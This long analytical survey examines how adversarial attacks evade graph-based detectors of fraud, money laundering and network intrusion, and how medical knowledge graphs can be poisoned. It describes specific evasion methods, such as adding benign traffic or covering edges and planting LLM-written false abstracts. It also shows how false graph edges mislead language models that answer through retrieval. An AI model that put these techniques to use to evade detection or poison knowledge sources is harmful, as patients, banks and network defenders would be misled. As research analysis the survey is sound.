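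The budget rule assumes that gangs with many connections have more resources. This is plausible for people who run hundreds of accounts, but in the news graph a fake article may have many connections only because it was popular. When Choi and colleagues varied the budget on that graph, the miss rate rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so beyond some point adding more accounts would help little.

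### How far these results carry

Some of the detectors performed poorly even before they were attacked. PC-GNN missed 59.1% of the gangs' fake reviews on the original graph and 94.2% after MonTi's attack. Its detection rate therefore fell from about 41% to 6%, but a firm would be unlikely to rely on a detector that already missed more than half of the fake reviews. On the news data, a plain GCN had an AUC of 92.5, compared with 86.4 for CARE-GNN and 77.9 for PC-GNN.

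The experiments may also have put the detectors at a disadvantage. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN were built for graphs with several types of link, and both filter each type separately. Choi and colleagues merged all the links into one type, as earlier attack studies had done. On Yelp, this mixes the few, highly informative links between reviews by the same user with millions of less informative ones. Choi and colleagues plan to extend MonTi to graphs with several link types, which would show how much the detectors gain from keeping the types separate.

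In other respects the experiments favour the attacker, who sees the whole graph, including strangers' links and features. A Yelp reviewer can reconstruct much of that graph by reading other people's reviews, but an insurance claimant can't see the insurer's other claims. MonTi also lets the attacker choose links freely, whereas fixed rules determine a real review's links. A new review that shares a product and a star rating with 300 others is linked to all 300, so the reviewer can't select the 80 most useful links. On the news graph, an attacker would have to post many tweets to create thousands of links.

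### Money laundering, credit and fake accounts

There is little evidence about attacks on real bank data, partly because few outsiders can get the data. *Graph Learning-Empowered Financial Fraud Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the data behind 18 methods for detecting financial fraud and money laundering. Eight used data from Alipay or other parts of its parent company, Ant, and others used data from the card network UnionPay, a Korean payment provider and an unnamed Asian bank. The paper lists PC-GNN under credit card fraud, but gives its data as Amazon and Yelp reviews.

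Liu and colleagues also tested PC-GNN on users of an Alibaba credit service, linked by trades, shared devices, money transfers and social ties. They wanted to find people who would fail to repay, and they measured detection without an attacker. Bitcoin payments are easier to study because they are public, but results from a currency that anyone can use without an identity check may not apply to a bank.

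*Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* (Heijmans, 2026) tested attacks on a money laundering detector that treats every payment between two accounts as a separate edge. Each synthetic graph had 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments. The detector's task was to identify whether each account took part in any of 11 patterns associated with laundering, such as a cycle, in which money returns to its starting point, or "fan-in", in which many accounts pay one.

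The attack redirects payments to different recipients without adding accounts or changing the senders, amounts or dates. For each payment, the algorithm keeps a probability p of redirecting it and a probability for each possible new recipient. It treats the payment as going partly to the old recipient, with strength 1 − p, and partly to the others, so that it can calculate gradients. At the end, it draws 25 complete sets of redirections at random from these probabilities and uses the most damaging one.

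Heijmans measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a detector that finds every case with no false alarms. When the attack redirected 10% of payments, the average over the patterns fell from 99% to 80%, and the score for cycles of five or six accounts fell from nearly 100% to below 65%. The attack hardly affected detection of accounts that pay many others, since it can't alter who sends a payment. Training the detector on attacked graphs raised the average under attack to about 88%.

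He also penalized the attack for changing the number of cycles of two or three accounts, a count that a bank might monitor separately. With a small penalty, the cycle counts stayed close to the original and the attack remained almost as effective. As in the injection attacks, this hides changes only in the statistic that the attacker thought to preserve.

The 19-point drop probably overstates what a launderer could do. The attacker knows the detector's parameters and can redirect 10% of the payments, about 4,900, chosen from anywhere in the network, including payments between strangers. Some of the answers counted as errors may also be correct, because the test keeps the old labels after the attack changes the graph. For example, redirecting one payment in a five-account cycle may break the cycle, so that the money no longer returns to its starting point, but the test still counts it as an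 error if the detector reports no cycle. A launderer who needed the money back would also have to find another route for it.

Tests of fake-account detectors have a similar problem with labels. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan describe a dataset that labels accounts as fake if they were gone after a certain period and as real if they were still active. The fake accounts that hid most successfully are therefore labeled real, and a detector that misses them is scored as correct.

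## Which medical graphs can be manipulated, and by whom?

How easily an outsider can change a medical graph depends on who supplies the records. Anyone who posts a paper online may be able to add an edge to a graph of medical knowledge, but a person needs access to the stored files to change a graph computed from a brain scan.

| Graph | Who supplies the records | What makes an edge | What an outsider can do |
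|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Claimants, doctors and agents | The insurer's rules about related claims | File claims, with an accomplice if the diagnosis is false |
| Patient similarity | Clinical staff and laboratory machines | Similar values in two patients' records | Give false answers about their own symptoms or habits |
| Medical literature | Authors of papers | A sentence that relates two things, such as a drug and a disease | Publish a paper or post a preprint |
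| Scans and tissue slides | Scanners and image-processing software | Nerve tracts between brain regions, or similarity between patches of tissue | Almost nothing without access to the files |

Insurance claims most resemble payments, and the MonTi experiment showed that added claims can hide fraudulent ones. Of the other three medical graphs, the one built from the medical literature is by far the most exposed to manipulation.

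### One false statement among millions of papers

The edges of a knowledge graph represent facts, such as that a drug treats a disease. Researchers use these graphs to look for new uses for existing drugs, so a drug's seller could profit from a false edge. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much effect a single false statement could have. Their graph came from the abstracts of 3,818,528 papers and contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

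To build such a graph, software finds the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence. It then takes the words that connect two names grammatically and looks up which relation those words express. If sentences disagree about how two things are related, the software keeps the most common relation. This protects well-studied pairs, because hundreds of true sentences about aspirin and headaches would outnumber a false one. But if no paper has ever connected a drug with a disease, one sentence can create an edge between them.

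Yang and colleagues ranked drugs with three link-embedding models, which learn a separate vector for each node and each type of relation. The simplest, DistMult, scores a possible edge by multiplying three vectors position by position and adding up the results:

```
score(drug, relation, disease) = Σ drug[k] × relation[k] × disease[k],   over positions k
```

Training raises the scores of edges in the graph relative to other combinations. A researcher can then rank all the drugs by score for a given disease.

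Before the attack, 1.9% of the drugs chosen for promotion ranked in the top ten for their target disease, and 0.3% ranked first. After Yang and colleagues added one edge between each drug and its target disease, 64.3% ranked in the top ten and 48.2% ranked first.

The models were trained on the false edge and then tested on the same edge, which makes this result less surprising. A model that perfectly reproduced its training data would have put nearly every promoted drug near the top. The ranking is still a problem in practice because it doesn't show a researcher whether a drug's position depends on one paper or on hundreds.

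An outsider usually can't add an edge to a medical graph directly, so the extraction software has to extract the false relation from a paper they write. Yang and colleagues picked 2,000 drug-disease pairs with no edge between them and substituted each pair's names into a real abstract. Four extraction programs each accepted the false relation for at least 30% of the pairs.

The main experiment used language models to write complete false abstracts. Adding a single abstract moved 71.3% of drug-disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. This is higher than the 64.3% for directly added edges, perhaps because the drugs in this experiment started closer to the top.

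It was harder to raise a drug's standing across all diseases at once. To measure that standing, Yang and colleagues used PageRank, a method in which each node receives importance from the nodes that link to it:

```
importance(v) = (1 − λ) / n  +  λ × Σ importance(u) / out(u),   over nodes u that link to v
```

Here n is the number of nodes, out(u) is the number of links leaving u, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The most valuable link comes from an important node with few other outgoing links. Added links kept raising a drug's rank until there were about ten of them, after which the gains levelled off. Of the ten drugs that gained most, four reached the top ten with only four added links. A false abstract was clearly less effective here than a link added by hand.

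### Filters, preprints and rare drugs

Screening the text of new papers did little to stop the attack. Even with a strict threshold, a detector based on the language model GPT-4 let through 78.2% of the false abstracts, and human evaluators couldn't easily tell them from abstracts written by people.

Screening the edges worked better. Yang and colleagues built a program that drops suspicious edges at three levels of strictness. Promoted drugs still rose substantially in the rankings at the low and medium levels. They rose much less at the strictest level, but the program also removed many true edges, which made the rankings less useful to honest researchers.

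Yang and colleagues also compared two graphs of the same size, one built from peer-reviewed articles and the other from bioRxiv preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. When the aim was to promote a drug for one disease, the preprint graph was more vulnerable at all three levels of filtering. They attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers. However, they put the false abstracts into both collections themselves, so the comparison doesn't measure how many false papers reviewers would have stopped, and the real difference could be larger.

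Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones, just as accounts with few links were easier to manipulate. Larger graphs with more node types were harder to manipulate, but the attack still worked on a graph with 120,000 nodes and ten node types when the filter was set to its lowest level.

### What carries over to graph neural networks

Link-embedding models don't pass messages between nodes, so we can't use these rankings to estimate how much one false paper would change a GNN's prediction. The extraction step is the same for a GNN, because the software creates the false edge before any model uses the graph.

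A new edge has no effect on a link-embedding model until someone retrains it, but it can change a GNN's next prediction without retraining.

Retraining on one false edge might affect a GNN less than it affected DistMult. The third link-embedding model, ConvE, was less sensitive to the added edge than the other two, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its nodes sharing many parameters. Nodes in a GNN also share learned functions. PageRank is the study's closest method to message passing, since each node repeatedly gathers values from its neighbours, but it uses no features and isn't trained on examples. The experiment would have to be repeated with a GNN to find out whether parameter sharing or message passing has the stronger effect.

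### False papers outside the laboratory

Yang and colleagues added their abstracts to a private copy of the literature, so they didn't test whether a public source would accept them. A Swedish team came closer to testing this in early 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine, the team invented a disease, bixonimania, and described it in two blog posts and two reports on a preprint server. The server has since removed both reports.

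According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated false information about the fabricated disease to users. The experiment involved chatbots rather than a GNN, but it shows that an outsider can get an absurd medical claim into a source that graph builders also use.

Peer review doesn't keep out all unreliable papers either. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that produces dubious papers for sale. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents often cited them. *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (Lacsina, 2026) describes a screening tool that flagged 250,000 papers for signs linked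 to paper mills, though a flag doesn't prove that a paper is fake.

People who buy such papers probably want a longer publication list and don't care which drug a graph is used to recommend, but extraction software would still add the papers' false statements to the graph as edges.

### When a language model consults the graph

Medical knowledge graphs increasingly supply facts to language models. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up material relevant to a question and gives it to the language model, which writes the answer. *MedKGent* (2025) describes a graph of 156,275 nodes and 2,971,384 facts that language models extracted from medical papers. Across seven sets of medical questions, five language models answered better with this graph than without it.

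The benefit depends on the model relying on the graph facts it receives. *ReGraM* (2026) presents a medical question-answering system that, when it finds at least ten facts in the graph for a question, instructs the language model to answer from those facts alone. The instruction should reduce invented answers, but it also stops the model from using its own knowledge to reject a false fact.

Language models don't always reject false information, even when they are free to do so. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added misleading context to medical questions that models had answered correctly, and the models abandoned correct answers. A poisoned graph could supply the same kind of context, although the context in this study didn't come from a graph.

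In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested false edges directly, using general-knowledge questions. Their attacker can see the graph and add a few edges between existing nodes, but can't delete anything, see inside the question-answering system, or learn the correct answers. In their example, a user asks in which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot. The correct chain of facts runs from the film to Manchester, Massachusetts, and then to the United States. Adding an edge from Manchester, Massachusetts, to England leads the system to answer "United Kingdom".

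The systems retrieved at least one false edge for over 90% of the attacked questions. They didn't always repeat it, because the language model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead. Models that were better at reasoning over graphs were also easier to mislead. One of the four systems tested uses a graph attention network to encode the retrieved facts, so in that system the false edge passes through a GNN before reaching the language model.

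The attacker in this study edits the graph directly, as anyone can do with Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. If a hospital or company builds its graph from papers, an outsider has to write text that the extraction software will turn into the edge they want. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) found that older text-poisoning attacks work much less well once software has converted the text into a graph. But it also found a new weakness, because one false relation can affect every question that depends on it. *KEPo* (2026) also reports that conventional attacks fail against such systems, and its own attack gets around this by presenting false facts as developments of existing ones.

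In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced a system's accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing less than 0.05% of the source text. However, they altered documents already in the collection, and an outsider can't rewrite other people's published abstracts.

Together, these studies make an attack through a medical knowledge graph plausible, but no published experiment appears to have traced a false paper from a journal or preprint server, through a working medical graph, to a wrong clinical answer.

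### Graphs of patients

In a patient-similarity graph, each node is a patient or a test result, and software links similar nodes. Parisot, Ktena and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Graph Convolutions for Population-based Disease Prediction*, introduced the use of graph convolutional networks on such graphs. They took each person's features from brain images and based the edges on personal characteristics such as age or sex. On ABIDE, a collection of brain scans for autism research, the model was 69.5% accurate, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier method.

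Many later graphs link each node to its k most similar nodes, where the designer chooses k. *Edges are all you need* (2025) does this with blood tests, measuring similarity across values such as haemoglobin and platelet counts. Software computes these edges from laboratory results, so patients don't create them the way customers create edges by paying someone.

This rule also changes how false records can affect a patient's neighbours. In the payment example, the account's owner diluted four risky neighbours by adding three safe ones. If k is 5, a patient always has five neighbours, so a false record has to displace one of them by being more similar to the patient than that neighbour is. Five sufficiently similar false records would displace them all.

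If the same measurements determine both the edges and the features, records similar enough to be linked also have similar features, so replacing a patient's neighbours changes little. This limits manipulation less in a graph like that of Parisot and colleagues, because a false record could match a patient's age and sex while containing a very different brain scan.

Hospital staff could add such a record, but few outsiders could. A patient can exaggerate pain or lie about smoking, and a clinician may record what they say. This gives patients some influence over their own features, but little control over which other patients become their neighbours in the graph.

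*Medical Applications of Graph Convolutional Networks Using Electronic Health Records* (Hoyt, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies published up to April 2024. The most common data came from intensive-care units, whose patients have little opportunity to shape their records. The review lists each study's limitations, such as rare diagnoses, noisy notes and results that may not generalise, but tampering isn't among them. This is weak evidence of safety because the reviewers searched for clinical uses and excluded a paper that focused on blockchain and security.

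One of the 25 studies involves outsiders more directly, describing an online self-diagnosis service that trains a model on hospital notes and applies it to symptoms entered by the public. Users can change their own results by entering false symptoms, but they would mainly mislead themselves. The risk would be greater if the service used the results to authorise a prescription or added users' entries to its training data.

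No study appears to have shown a realistic attack by an outsider on a GNN built from hospital records.

### Graphs computed from scans

Researchers have run more robustness tests on graphs computed from medical images, but these tests usually change numbers that only an insider could access. In *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, Srinivasan, Raja and colleagues (2025) studied maps of the brain's wiring, with 379 brain regions as nodes and the nerve tracts between them as edges. The models predicted a person's sex, a common test for this kind of data.

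After training, the researchers changed the node features with a standard method, the fast gradient sign method:

```
x′ = x + ε × sign( gradient of the model's error with respect to x )
```

The attack changes every feature by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. On children's scans, the most accurate model before the attack was a GCN with extra connections that skip layers. Its accuracy fell from 83% to below 40%, which is worse than guessing, when ε was 0.0005 or more. A simpler GCN, which started at 79%, withstood the attack best, followed by an ordinary neural network.

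Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the first model failed partly because it was more complex and had learned noise in its training data. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, since the ordinary network had about 74 million parameters and the model that failed had 4.8 million. The test was also small, since the dataset covered only 135 children and each test set included about a fifth of them.

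The attack requires the model's parameters and the correct answer for each person. Someone lying in a scanner can move their head, but can't shift every feature by 0.0005 in a chosen direction. The researchers also treat the attack as a possible guide to how a model handles ordinary noise, though it is a harsher test because random noise rarely pushes every feature in the most harmful direction at once.

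Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary-Robust Graph-Based Learning of WSIs*, are clearer about who the attacker might be. They grade prostate cancer from digital images of tissue slides, using graphs in which each node is a small patch of the slide and edges join similar patches. They consider an attacker who tampers with the images in cloud storage or with the graphs made from them.

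| Share of graphs attacked | Plain GNN | GAT | Their model, with a noise-removal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.88% | 77.18% | 81.34% |
| 10% | 76.07% | 76.63% | 79.27% |
| 25% | 75.19% | 75.57% | 79.02% |
| 50% | 73.43% | 74.49% | 78.08% |

These accuracies fall only slightly, but the percentages are the share of graphs the researchers attacked, so each figure seems to average attacked and untouched cases. If accuracy on the untouched graphs stayed the same, a plain GNN's accuracy on the attacked half would have fallen by about seven points. Attacks on the images themselves reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The researchers calculated those image changes on a different model, trained on everyday photographs, so the attack may have been weaker than one designed for the cancer model.

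An intruder with access to the stored files could also do something simpler, such as swap two patients' slides. For graphs like these, the most important protection is controlling who can alter the files.

Researchers who hold research scans have the easiest access to them, and some have a motive to make a model look better than it is. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023) showed that small changes to brain-connectivity data could either falsely improve a model's results or ruin them. The altered data remained almost identical to the original, with a correlation of 0.99.

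*Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* (2023) gives examples, mostly with models other than GNNs. On brain data from 1,126 people, a simple classifier predicted sex with 79% accuracy before the manipulation and 100% after it. The manipulation could also change which of two methods appeared better. On another dataset, one version of the changes gave a specialised brain-network model 85% accuracy and an ordinary neural network 52%, while another version gave them 80% and 99%.

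## How does extra traffic hide an intrusion from a graph-based detector?

Extra traffic can hide an intrusion because a graph-based detector scores each connection partly by the other connections at the same endpoints. An intruder who controls a computer can make it send ordinary traffic along with the malicious traffic, so that the detector averages the two. The intruder doesn't need access to stored files, because the graph changes whenever a machine on the network sends something.

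### Flow graphs and line graphs

These detectors usually work from flow records. Each record summarises one exchange between two endpoints, giving their addresses and ports, the duration, and the packet and byte counts. In a flow graph, each endpoint is a node and each record is an edge, with the record's numbers as its features. The model detects intrusions by classifying edges.

Lo, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *E-GraphSAGE*, adapted GraphSAGE to this task. They argued that a detector that examines each flow alone can miss attacks spread over many flows, such as a scan in which several machines probe a network. In their graph, an endpoint is an address combined with a port. Endpoints have no features of their own, so every node starts with a vector of ones and the rest of its description comes from its flows. Each round of the model computes

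```
m(v)  = mean of the features of all flows at node v
h′(v) = ReLU( W × ( h(v) followed by m(v) ) )
```

After two rounds, the model describes a flow by joining the vectors of its two endpoints. The classifier therefore receives a flow's own features only through the averages at its two endpoints. Two flows between the same endpoints always get the same score, even if only one is malicious.

Suppose a malicious flow of 1,000 packets is the only flow at its source port, so the average packet count there is 1,000. If the intruder sends an ordinary flow of 20 packets from the same port, the average drops to 510. The average of every other feature also moves halfway towards its value in the ordinary flow.

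In a line graph, each flow is a node with its own features, and an edge joins any two flows that share an endpoint. A detector can then use the original GraphSAGE, in which extra flows change the summary of a flow's neighbours but can't dilute the flow's own features. The drawback is that a line graph can have far more edges. An endpoint with 1,000 flows has 1,000 edges in a flow graph but produces 499,500 in a line graph, one for every pair of flows.

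In either graph, as noted earlier, an intruder can add flows but not delete them.

### Altered flows and added flows

Venturi and colleagues tested E-GraphSAGE and a line-graph version of GraphSAGE against an intruder who knows much less than most attackers in the experiments above. The intruder knows some addresses on the network but not the model's parameters or its full list of features. The intruder sends more traffic to random destinations, without querying the detector or using a surrogate model.

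Venturi and colleagues used two public datasets. CTU-13 contains traffic from a medium-sized network with several active botnets (groups of infected computers under one controller), and ToN-IoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices under various attacks. They trained a separate detector for each of five botnets and eight other attacks, using about ten benign flows for every malicious one. Without interference, E-GraphSAGE detected an average of 93.4% of malicious flows on CTU-13 and 97.1% on ToN-IoT, while the line-graph model detected 91.6% and 98.0%.

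They first altered the malicious flows themselves, increasing the duration, the packet count and the bytes sent and received by 1 to 1,024. They compared the two GNNs with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and examines each flow alone. On CTU-13, the random forest's detection rate fell to about 10% under the largest changes, while the GNNs' rates fell very little. On ToN-IoT, the random forest's rate fell less, and the GNNs' rates didn't fall at all. *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for robust Intrusion Detection* (2021) had reported similar results for changes to packet sizes and timing.

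Adding flows worked much better. Venturi and colleagues copied benign flows from the test data and changed their source to a compromised node. With one such flow per compromised node, E-GraphSAGE missed most of the botnets' malicious flows. The line-graph model withstood more added flows, but its detection rate fell below 50% for most botnets once each node had more than five. On ToN-IoT, detection rates fell less, though most of the E-GraphSAGE detectors still declined sharply after the first few added flows.

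A detector can withstand 1,024 extra packets in a malicious flow but fail when one benign flow is added next to it. One likely reason is that the extra packets change at most four features, while the added flow shifts the whole average towards normal traffic.

### How much traffic is "one flow"?

One flow per compromised node can add up to a lot of traffic. Since a node is an address and a port, and a computer has more than 65,000 ports, one infected machine can account for thousands of nodes. The table shows the test graphs for four of the attacks:

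| Attack | Malicious flows | Compromised nodes | Edges in the graph | Malicious flows per compromised node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menti botnet | 204 | 201 | 8,558 | 1.0 |
| Rbot botnet | 6,877 | 3,404 | 265,670 | 2.0 |
| Distributed denial of service | 3,682 | 3,546 | 77,834 | 1.0 |
| Denial of service | 4,630 | 202 | 97,899 | 22.9 |

For Rbot, adding "one flow" per node means adding 3,404 flows, about half the number of malicious flows they are supposed to hide. That is 1.3% of the number of edges in the graph, but perhaps 2.6% of the number of flows, because edge counts in a later study by the same group suggest that each flow is counted as two edges, one in each direction. At the highest setting, 20 flows per node, the intruder adds 68,080 flows.

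The new flows also go to nodes with few links, where they have the most effect. A typical compromised node in the Menti data has one malicious flow, so a single added benign flow makes up half of the node's new average.

The denial-of-service attack, in which a few sources flood a target, was the exception. Even 20 added benign flows per node hardly affected its detection. Venturi and colleagues suggest that this is because it had the fewest compromised nodes of the eight ToN-IoT attacks, which limited the intruder's influence. That can't be the whole reason, since the Menti botnet had one fewer compromised node and was easy to hide. The number of malicious flows per node, shown in the last column of the table, seems to be a better explanation. With about 23 at each node, one benign flow makes up only 4% of the average, and 20 still leave the malicious flows in the majority.

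Each extra flow also has to use the same source port as the malicious flow, or it will attach to a different node. Programs normally get a new port for each connection, so an analyst might notice thousands of ports that each connected to two unrelated destinations.

Adding new nodes seemed to work much less well. The compromised machines sent benign flows to endpoints that weren't yet in the graph. One new endpoint had no visible effect on E-GraphSAGE. E-GraphSAGE's detection rate fell consistently only with at least 100 new endpoints and five flows to each, and it approached zero for almost all attacks with 1,000 endpoints and 20 flows to each. The line-graph model mostly held up even then, except against the Murlo botnet and network scanning.

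But the tests with few new nodes also used far fewer flows. One new endpoint with 20 flows adds only 20 flows across all 3,404 Rbot nodes, while the earlier test added one flow per node. With 1,000 new endpoints and 20 flows to each, there are about six flows per Rbot node. The number of benign flows per compromised node may therefore explain the results better than whether the destination was new.

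### Malicious decoys and false alarms

An intruder can also add malicious flows. Venturi and colleagues had compromised machines send them to random endpoints, most of which otherwise had only benign traffic. This also reduced detection, although E-GraphSAGE's decline was less steep than with added benign flows. For five of the 13 attacks, the detection rate rose again at the highest settings, apparently because so many malicious flows formed a pattern the detectors could recognise. Detection of the distributed denial-of-service attack hardly changed, because it already consists of many malicious flows and a few more don't disguise it.

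These decoys can also cause false alarms about innocent machines. Suppose a printer's port has one ordinary flow and a compromised machine sends it one malicious flow. Half of the average at that port now comes from malicious traffic, so the detector may flag the ordinary flow as well. The same malicious flow would hardly change the average at a busy server with thousands of flows.

Venturi and colleagues warn that enough false alarms would amount to a denial of service, since analysts couldn't work through them all. They report how many malicious flows the detectors caught under attack, but not how many false alarms the decoys caused.

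Even a small increase in the false alarm rate would matter, because there is so much benign traffic. On a network with ten million benign flows a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points means 10,000 more false alarms. Some detectors produce far too many even when the intruder adds no extra traffic. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, mixed simulated attacks into traffic from a real company. In one test, a graph-based detector called Argus caught 528 attack events but also flagged 1,529,202 normal events, about 2,900 for each attack event it caught.

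### Training on relocated flows

In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Galli, Venturi and colleagues tried to protect E-GraphSAGE through adversarial training on examples of added traffic. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the original attacks.

The method first trains the model on unaltered data for 100 rounds. It then copies some of the benign flows and gives the copies new endpoints, chosen from the 1% of nodes with the fewest links. The copies keep their features and their benign label. Training continues for another 100 rounds, with more copies added every 20 rounds. Some of the nodes that receive these copies probably also have malicious flows, so the model learns that malicious and benign flows can share a node.

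The defence improved detection most for the Menti botnet. Without it, E-GraphSAGE detected every Menti flow in the unaltered test graph, but an average of only 2.7% after the intruder added between one and 20 benign flows per compromised node. With the defence, the average was 92.6%. Detection also improved clearly for Rbot, Murlo, distributed denial of service and password cracking. The gains were smaller for some other attacks, and none of the protected detectors caught everything.

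The defence did not lower the average F1 score on unaltered data. This score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, rose slightly from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT.

False alarms increased for some attacks. For the Virut botnet, precision fell from 97.9% to 94.7%. The test had ten benign flows for every malicious one, so the share of benign flows wrongly flagged rose from about 0.2% to 0.5%. A network with a million benign flows a day would have about 3,300 more false alarms daily. The protected Virut detector also caught more of the malicious flows, 94.4% instead of 91.3%, so part of the increase in false alarms may come from its being more likely to flag any flow.

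The improvement for Menti is impressive, but the defence was tested on attacks much like those used to train it, since both sets add benign flows to nodes with few links. Galli and colleagues note that adversarial training generally works only against attacks that resemble its training examples and can give a false sense of security. They didn't test an intruder who knows about the defence and chooses the extra traffic to evade it.

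### Detectors that learn normal traffic

E-GraphSAGE needs labelled examples of attacks. Argus and two other graph-based detectors, Euler and VGRNN, instead learn which machines normally communicate and flag connections that seem unlikely. They build a separate graph for each time window, often an hour or less.

Wang and colleagues tested all three with an attack that other researchers had developed to hide improper access to electronic health records. The attack uses the detector's gradients to choose harmless-looking connections, called covering edges, to add around a malicious one. It succeeds only if the detector accepts both the malicious connection and the covering edges.

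On data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, adding five covering edges per malicious connection hid every attack from VGRNN. On the company's data, adding 50 hid only 4% of attacks, compared with the 3% that VGRNN missed without any covering edges. Wang and colleagues suggest that the detectors were harder to evade on the company's data because they were less accurate there. They flagged so much normal traffic that they also flagged the most useful covering edges.

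Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, repeated the test but counted only malicious connections that the detector had originally caught. (Hassan had also worked on the earlier study.) The table shows the smallest number of covering edges, out of the five budgets tested, that hid all of them:

| Detector | Los Alamos | OpTC (simulated company) | CIC-IDS-2017 (laboratory) | Wang and colleagues' company data |
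|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 2 | 20 | None hidden, even with 50 | Nothing caught |
| Euler | 5 | 10 | Nothing caught | Nothing caught |
| VGRNN | 2 | 93.8% hidden with 50 | 2 | Nothing caught |

In six of the eight cases where the detector had caught any malicious connections, 20 or fewer covering edges per connection were enough to hide them all. One of these cases is weak evidence because VGRNN had caught only three connections on CIC-IDS-2017. Argus had caught 352 malicious connections on the Los Alamos data, so hiding them all with two edges each could take up to 704 new connections.

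This attacker knows the model's parameters, unlike the one in the study by Venturi and colleagues. The results therefore show how easily a very well-informed intruder can evade detection. An intruder without the parameters would probably need more traffic or a good surrogate model.

The last column is puzzling, because Wang and colleagues had found that the same detectors caught most attacks on the company's data, though with many false alarms. The difference may come from how each study set the threshold for an alarm. Euler and Argus set theirs from a random sample of traffic. When Zhao and Hassan ran Euler ten times on the company's data and changed only this sample, its detection rate varied by 70.4 percentage points. With a threshold this unstable, a detector can seem robust in one test and miss the attacks in another even without extra traffic.

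Zhao and Hassan also built a much simpler detector that uses no neural network, only statistics such as how many contacts a machine has and how often two machines have communicated before. By their main measure of accuracy, it beat all five published systems on two of the four datasets. The covering-edge attack can't run against it because it has no graph model whose gradients the attack could follow. But the detector isn't necessarily safe, since extra traffic would still change these statistics.

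### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records activity on a computer. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its edges are events in the system's audit log, such as a process reading a file or starting another process. *MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A malicious website exploits a flaw in a browser extension and downloads a program, which steals data and installs a second program to scan the network. The graph links these steps into a chain, even though each may look harmless alone.

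An intruder can't remove these events if the audit log is secure, but can make a malicious process also do ordinary things, such as opening the files a normal program would open. Security researchers have called this mimicry since 2002. Sang and colleagues credit Goyal and others with the first practical demonstration against provenance-based detectors, in 2023. *Marlin* (2024) distinguishes between inserting extra steps into the chain of malicious events and adding ordinary activity around it. Adding ordinary activity is closer to adding benign flows to a network, because it makes a malicious node's neighbourhood look normal.

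Sang and colleagues designed their detector, MirGuard, to recognise a system's behaviour even when some details change. During training, it makes altered copies of each graph by adding and removing nodes and edges and exchanging features between nodes of the same type. The alterations must be possible on a computer. For example, a process may write to a file or open a network connection, but a file can't contact the network by itself.

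The model then learns by comparing copies, a method called contrastive learning. If p(i) and p(j) are the vectors for two altered copies of the same graph, training minimises

```
loss = −log( exp( sim(p(i), p(j)) / τ )  /  Σ exp( sim(p(i), p(k)) / τ ) )
```

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the copies being compared, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the two copies have similar vectors and copies of other graphs have different ones. The vectors should therefore change little when someone adds a few events.

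To detect an attack, MirGuard groups the vectors of normal activity into clusters. It measures how far each new vector is from the centre of the nearest cluster and divides that distance by the average distance in the training data. If the result is above a threshold, MirGuard raises an alarm.

Sang and colleagues compared MirGuard with three other detectors, apparently on CADETS, one of the DARPA datasets. The table shows the AUC when the attack adds edges between malicious and benign nodes:

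| Attack rate | Threatrace | MAGIC | FLASH | MirGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.996 |
| 20% | 0.854 | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.984 |
| 50% | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.972 |

All four detectors performed better when the attack changed the features of malicious nodes instead of adding edges. At a rate of 50%, MAGIC had an AUC of 0.957 with changed features and 0.745 with added edges. Venturi and colleagues found the same pattern in network traffic.

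MirGuard's advantage looks large, but some of the paper's other figures can't be right. For added edges at 50%, the paper lists a precision of 0.334 and an F1 score of 0.533 for MAGIC. At that precision, the F1 score couldn't be above about 0.50 even if MAGIC caught every attack. If the precision is correct, two thirds of MAGIC's alarms were false, compared with about 6% before the attack. Edges between malicious and benign nodes may have made the benign ones look suspicious, as the decoy traffic could do to the printer.

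The attack rates are also very high. The CADETS graph has 3.3 million edges, so a rate of 10% would add about 330,000. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder would struggle to make this many changes unnoticed. Smaller attacks aimed at a few important processes would be more realistic, but the comparison doesn't include them. MirGuard also trains on graphs with the same general kinds of changes, at a rate of 50%, so this test favours it, much as the test by Galli and colleagues favours their defence.

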